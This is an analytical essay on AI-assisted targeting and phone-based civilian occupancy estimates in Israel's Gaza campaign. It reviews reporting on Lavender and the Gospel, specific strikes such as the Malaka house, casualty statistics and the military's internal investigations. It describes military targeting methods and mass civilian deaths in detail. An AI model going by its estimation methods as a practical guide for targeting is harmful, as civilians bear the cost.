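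The military also objects that intelligence staff know only the early stages of the process, and Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, makes the same point against the film. As the military describes them, the later stages mostly deal with the weapon, the expected harm and whether to go ahead, so the objection is a reason to doubt an analyst's account of how many people a strike was expected to kill. It is a much weaker reason to doubt his account of how his unit decided that a man belonged to Hamas, because that decision is made in the early stages.

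Senior officers debated the quality of the intelligence that AI gathered and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation of the target bank and the Gospel. Some also asked whether the focus on AI had weakened the military's other intelligence abilities.

### What the software changed

In his February 2024 commentary, Sylvia doubted that the Gospel could do what early reports claimed. A system that produced finished targets would have to take in many kinds of data, weigh the reliability of each item, combine the results with existing records and estimate civilian casualties. He thought it much more likely that software found patterns and pointed to places worth examining, while people created the targets. Ten months later, the Times team described a similar method, in which software flagged a phone and a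 soldier listened.

Sylvia had doubts about the software, but he did not defend the bombing. He argued that if people created and approved every target, they also knew what the strikes would do. He assumed that they knew almost everything about conditions at each location, but the Times team's evidence that estimates of civilian presence were rough contradicts this. By mid-2024, he wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and that the military seemed to use AI more for speed than for accuracy. He added that nobody could fully test the claims unless the military opened its systems to inspection.

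Defenders of the military say AI reduces harm. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, the cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott gives the example of a building that an aircraft can attack from several directions. From one side the blast would reach a neighbouring house, and from another only open ground. Software can help planners compare the options. The article also points out that Abraham's own sources said a strike on someone Lavender had marked remained subject to a check on collateral damage.

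Rott's example is about how to bomb a target that officers have already chosen. The criticism of Lavender and the Gospel is mainly about how many targets they produced and how well people checked those targets. Software could reduce the deaths in an average strike and still increase total deaths by making many more strikes possible.

In a November 2026 article for +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel argues that when software produces targets by the thousand and officers approve them in seconds, a human signature on each strike is very little guide to who is dying or how many. Under the laws of war, attacks are judged one at a time, so each strike can look defensible while the campaign kills an enormous number of people. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

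He is right that separate approvals do not limit the total, especially after the high command removed the limit of 500 endangered civilians a day. It is harder to establish his further claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. According to Goodfriend, former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said the new tools could supply at least 100 targets a day, whereas intelligence units had once found about 50 a year. At 100 a day, the tools would have supplied 3,500 targets in those 35 days, less than a quarter of the army's total. The rest would have had to come from a faster system, the old target bank or other intelligence work. Netanyahu's reply to Halevi suggests that a shortage of approved targets might not have held back the bombing for long.

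The software's effect also depended on the orders. Under the pre-war limits, officers could have used the Gospel to locate thousands of junior fighters at home, but they could not have struck most of them because too many relatives and neighbours would have been at risk. The order of 7 October removed that obstacle. Without the software, officers would have had the same authority, but they would have had to find the fighters by listening to far more calls than they could follow.

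## What individual strikes and casualty counts show

### The phone map of October 2023

In mid-October 2023 the military showed Times reporters a live map of where people in Gaza were, during a visit to its southern command headquarters in Beersheba. It had just ordered more than a million residents to leave the north and was tracking their movements through mobile phone signals. According to Newser's *Israel Is Tracking Those Fleeing Gaza* (2023), which summarises the Times report, a neighbourhood appeared white or red while most residents were still there and turned yellow and green as they left. A general said a brigade commander would know from the colours whether he could use tanks or infantry in the area.

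The military presented the map as a way to protect civilians, and did so again that December in The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023). By then, green marked areas that up to 75 percent of residents had left, so at least a quarter remained. Residents described confusing instructions. In parts of eastern Khan Younis, leaflets told people on a Monday to flee to Rafah and the next day to stay inside shelters and schools.

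Such a map can help a commander judge whether a district is emptying, but it cannot show who is in a particular house. JNS's *IDF prepares for next stages of unprecedented Gaza evacuation effort* cites a military official as saying that the data went to air units as well as ground and naval ones.

### Estimating how many people were in a building

Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times team how intelligence officers estimated the civilian deaths a strike might cause when they lacked better information. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals reaching mobile phone towers. By comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels, it then estimated what share of the residents remained. Officers typically assumed that the people in any one building had left at the same rate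 as everyone else in the sector:

expected occupants = prewar residents of the building × share of the sector's residents still there

This is a simple multiplication, and the Times team calls it a crude statistical model, not AI.

Officers could check a building much more closely when they had time. Three officers said they sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the conversations around him, and could learn how many floors he had climbed. Officers could also try to trace the phones of the building's other known prewar residents one by one, which gave them evidence about those particular people instead of the neighbourhood average that the formula used. Tracing could take more than an hour, and seven officials and soldiers said officers often lacked the time or resources, particularly for low-ranking militants early in the war.

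Spending an hour tracing phones for each of 500 targets a day would take about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Hundreds of intelligence officers were searching for targets at the time, so the military could probably have traced phones for many more strikes by reassigning some of them. It could also have attacked fewer targets. The IDF's argument that the law requires only feasible precautions therefore depends partly on whether the military had a choice about the pace of its attacks.

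### The Malaka house

On 16 November 2023 Israel bombed a three-storey house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. The military told The Times it was trying to destroy a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, and by November most people had left the neighbourhood. If 15 percent of residents remained (a figure invented for illustration), the formula would give 16 × 0.15 = 2.4, or about two people.

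Two surviving brothers, Hazem and Nidal Malaka, said 52 people were in the house, because dozens of relatives had moved in after the war began. They counted at least 42 dead and 10 survivors, and gave the reporters a family tree and photographs of many of the people on it. The Times article does not give the military's estimate. It infers from how empty the neighbourhood was that the formula would have suggested only a handful of people.

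The displaced relatives account for most of the error. Even if nobody had left Zeitoun, the formula would have given 16 people, less than a third of those present. Three officers said the model did not account for people gathering in large groups during a war. An estimate can be right on average and still be far off for a single house. If ten houses had 16 prewar residents each, and the 24 people who remained all sheltered in one of them, the formula would give 2.4 people per house. The total would be correct, but nine houses would be empty and the tenth would hold ten times the estimate. The problem is worse when officers choose a house because they think a militant is sleeping there, because they already have reason to believe the house is occupied, and his family may well be with him.

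Power cuts and network failures made inhabited areas look empty, because a phone without charge or signal looks the same as one whose owner has left. Phone service failed across Gaza several hours before the Malaka strike, so even officers using the more careful method of tracing the prewar residents might have found no phones. With a working network, they would still have been looking for 16 people, not 52. Tower signals also locate phones imprecisely, so the military could count a phone in the wrong sector and make its estimate too high or too low.

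Even before the war, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilians, so an estimate of two would have been low enough for some strikes. If officers relied on the formula here, the old limits would not necessarily have stopped the strike.

Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Another check on his location could have shown that he was gone, but a better occupancy formula could not.

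### Warnings about the estimate

From November 2023, senior officers of the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise, according to two senior US military officials. Israeli air force analysts spent November and December urging colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians. According to internal military assessments, little or nothing happened for at least several weeks.

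The military made those assessments itself, so they are harder to dismiss than anonymous testimony. Legally, a commander who relies in good faith on a bad estimate may still have judged reasonably, but that defence weakens once specialists have warned that the estimates are unreliable. The Times article does not identify which commanders heard the warnings, and the military did not answer questions about the model in its statement to the paper.

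Human Rights Watch criticised the use of phone data in September 2024, drawing partly on different evidence. In May it had found data that the military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data covered 620 blocks and included population figures, troop presence and the number of attacks. The population figures were consistent with census data about ten years old, and the troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023, around the time of the Malaka strike. If officers used these population figures as their baseline, their estimates were out of date before the phone data introduced further errors.

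Human Rights Watch argued that cell tower data could lead commanders to wrongly conclude that few or no civilians were in an area. It could not confirm what the military used the published data for, or document when and where the military used the tools. It therefore criticized the method without linking it to any particular strike.

Two intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* said the military was still using the method in 2025. One said the evacuation tables showed a whole area of Khan Younis as green, meaning that no more than 20 percent of residents remained, when this was clearly untrue.

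The magazine's sources said the estimates let the army approve more strikes while claiming they were proportionate. They blamed the deaths on lenient policy rather than a mistake. Their account goes further than that of the Times team, which described flawed methods and ignored warnings. Two anonymous sources cannot establish what the whole army believed, but after the warnings of 2023, it is hard to argue that nobody in the military knew about the problem.

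### Two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar

In August 2014, Israel struck the central Gaza home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad. Officers first phoned two neighbours to warn of an attack nearby, and the military then dropped a small warning munition, known as a roof knock, on the house. Everyone got out, including Najjar.

On the evening of 10 October 2023, an Israeli jet bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. The attack killed him, 20 relatives and at least one neighbour, according to his brother Suleiman and records from Gaza's health authorities. Thirteen of the dead were his nephews and nieces, including a two-month-old baby. The Times team identified the weapon as an American-made one-ton precision bomb from a guidance fin that the family said they found in the rubble. The bomb destroyed the three-storey building and its five apartments.

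The loosened orders are an obvious explanation for the difference, since they had made roof knocks optional and raised the usual limit to 20 civilians. But the warnings in 2014 also let Najjar escape, and the IDF says the law does not require a warning when a target might escape. That argument addresses the missing warning but does not explain why the air force used a one-ton bomb or could not wait until he left his relatives.

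The military confirmed that it was targeting a member of Islamic Jihad and declined to say more. The strike killed at least 21 other people, one more than the standard limit of 20. Outsiders can't tell whether officers expected 20 deaths or five without seeing the military's estimate from before the strike. The article does not report that AI helped find the target, and Israel had known who he was for at least nine years.

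### The strike on Ibrahim Biari

Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp in northern Gaza on 31 October 2023, targeting the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. Three officers said Israeli commanders knowingly endangered more than 100 civilians in the strike. Airwars counts 126 to 143 civilians killed, including 68 children, and 12 to 24 fighters, or between five and 12 civilians for each fighter.

The number of fighters killed is consistent with the IDF's claim that it attacked some senior figures together with their men, but it does not show whether the expected harm was excessive. In the Malaka case, a low estimate could explain why officers approved the strike. If the three officers are right about Biari, commanders accepted the likely deaths in advance.

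Frenkel and Odenheimer reported in April 2025 that Israeli intelligence had been unable to find Biari, and that engineers in Unit 8200 then added AI to an existing audio tool. Officers reportedly used the tool on his calls to get an approximate location, and ordered the strike on that basis. People decided how many civilian deaths to accept, though the tool may have made the attack possible.

The tighter limits of January 2024 did not apply to strikes on the most senior commanders, which remained very deadly. In July 2024, an attack aimed at Muhammad Deif, one of Hamas's top military commanders, killed at least 55 civilians, according to Airwars.

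### Bombs and deaths across the campaign

Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the next eight months combined. Ninety percent of the bombs it dropped in the first two weeks weighed 1,000 or 2,000 pounds. Two officers said that by November the air force was running short of the kits that turn unguided bombs into precision weapons, so pilots had to use less accurate bombs. Two senior Israeli officials said Israel destroyed whole office towers with one-ton bombs even when a smaller munition could have killed the target. A senior officer replied that heavy bombs were necessary to hit tunnels. This may explain their use in some strikes, but not in those where a smaller munition would have worked.

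Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier. Together these strikes killed at least 2,040 people, but they were a small part of the bombing. At the pace the army reported for the first 35 days of the war, it would have attacked more than 10,000 targets in October, or roughly 80 for every strike in Airwars' count.

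Some deadly strikes may be missing from that count. The first reports of the Malaka strike emerged only when phone service returned three days later. Hazem Malaka said most of the dead did not appear in official records, because their bodies were still under the rubble and had never reached a hospital.

Gaza's health ministry counted more than 15,000 dead in the first two months of the war, without separating civilians from fighters. In December 2023 an Israeli official told The Washington Post that slightly more than 5,000 of about 15,000 dead were Hamas combatants. That is about two civilians for every fighter, though the ratio depends on whom the military counts as a fighter.

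These totals do not show how much AI contributed to the death toll. In the same few weeks, the military used automated tools on a vast scale, raised its civilian-risk limits, attacked many more kinds of target, largely gave up roof knocks and dropped mostly heavy bombs. Hamas was hiding fighters and weapons in homes and firing rockets from residential areas. Each of these factors could have raised the death toll, and some reinforced each other. For example, faster target-finding left less time to check who was in a building.

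The individual cases do not separate the effect of AI from that of the looser rules either. Najjar was a long-known commander, and the Malaka strike was aimed at a tunnel. AI reportedly helped to find Biari, but the strike also needed exceptional approval. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare strikes on targets found with AI and targets found without it, under the same limits and with similar bombs and buildings. They would need the military's files.

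### Counting the dead after a strike

Eleven officers involved in target selection told the Times team that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its after-action reviews. Without a count, officers could not learn that a house they thought held two people had held 52, and could not correct the formula. +972 Magazine's sources also said in 2025 that the army did not count civilian deaths after strikes.

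The military disputes this. In its statement of 1 October 2026, published by Ben Kimon, it said it assesses the aftermath of its strikes, including unintended civilian harm, and that these assessments had led to reviews of "hundreds of incidents". It did not say what share of strikes it assessed or how it counted the dead. Hundreds of reviews would cover a small fraction of the strikes. The reviews would also be a poor test of the occupancy formula if the military chose incidents because something had visibly gone wrong. To test the formula, it would also have to count deaths in a sample of ordinary strikes.

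### What the reviews led to

A military body called the General Staff Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism examines incidents that may involve crimes. Military prosecutors then decide whether to open a criminal investigation. The IDF said in a statement to The Independent that the body examines incidents such as alleged harm to aid organisations, shelters and medical facilities. The statement did not mention strikes on family homes, though its list was not exhaustive.

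Dan Owen of Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group that monitors the mechanism, counts at least 1,456 incidents referred to it by July 2024 (Owen 2026, *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*). By August 2026 the mechanism had completed about 150 reviews, according to the IDF, or roughly one for every ten of those referrals.

On 19 August 2026 the military announced decisions in five cases that had drawn global attention, as Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* notes. The military opened two criminal investigations, one into the killing of five-year-old Hind Rajab, her relatives and two paramedics in January 2024, and the other into the killing of 15 people, most of them rescue workers, in Tel al-Sultan in March 2025. In both cases ground troops had fired on vehicles. The military closed the other three cases, including the April 2024 airstrikes that killed seven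 World Central Kitchen aid workers. None of the five was a strike that the Times team had reconstructed.

The announcement also left out many killings that Israel had promised to investigate, including the August 2025 hospital strikes that killed five journalists (Frankel and Magdy, 2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*).

The World Central Kitchen case shows how hard it would be to prosecute someone for a bad estimate. According to i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026), troops wrongly believed that the vehicles contained Hamas operatives. The review found serious failures, but prosecutors saw no reasonable suspicion of a crime, given the indicators the commanders had at the time. The military had already removed two officers and reprimanded others. By the same reasoning, a commander who bombed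 the Malaka house believing that it held two people would probably not face charges.

A review of a single strike can easily miss the people who kept the formula in use after the warnings, though they might bear more responsibility. Owen objects that the focus on exceptional incidents obscures the responsibility of the senior officials who set the policy. He also sees a conflict of interest, because the Military Advocate General both gives legal advice on operations and decides whether to investigate strikes. By his count, Israel had convicted two soldiers for harming Palestinians since October 2023, neither for an airstrike.

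BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, looked for the results of reviews that the Israeli military had publicly announced. It searched more than 60,000 news reports and found 300 incidents with such reviews, the Greek news site LiFO reported in October 2026. The military had published outcomes for 28 and none for 254, and the status of the other 18 was unclear. Of the 254, 158 took place in Gaza, according to Haberler's *BBC Verify, İsrail ordusunun 254 olay soruşturmasını kamuoyuna açmadığını tespit etti* (2026). The figures cover many kinds of alleged harm, so they do not show how many airstrike reviews remain unresolved.

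Bell-Cross (2026), in *BBC Verify accused of ‘bad faith’ in its reporting*, reports the criticism that the military had only weeks to answer questions about hundreds of incidents, whereas comparable British investigations take years. This criticism is fair for recent or complicated cases, but less convincing for incidents from the first months of the war, which were almost three years old when the BBC's count ended in August 2026.
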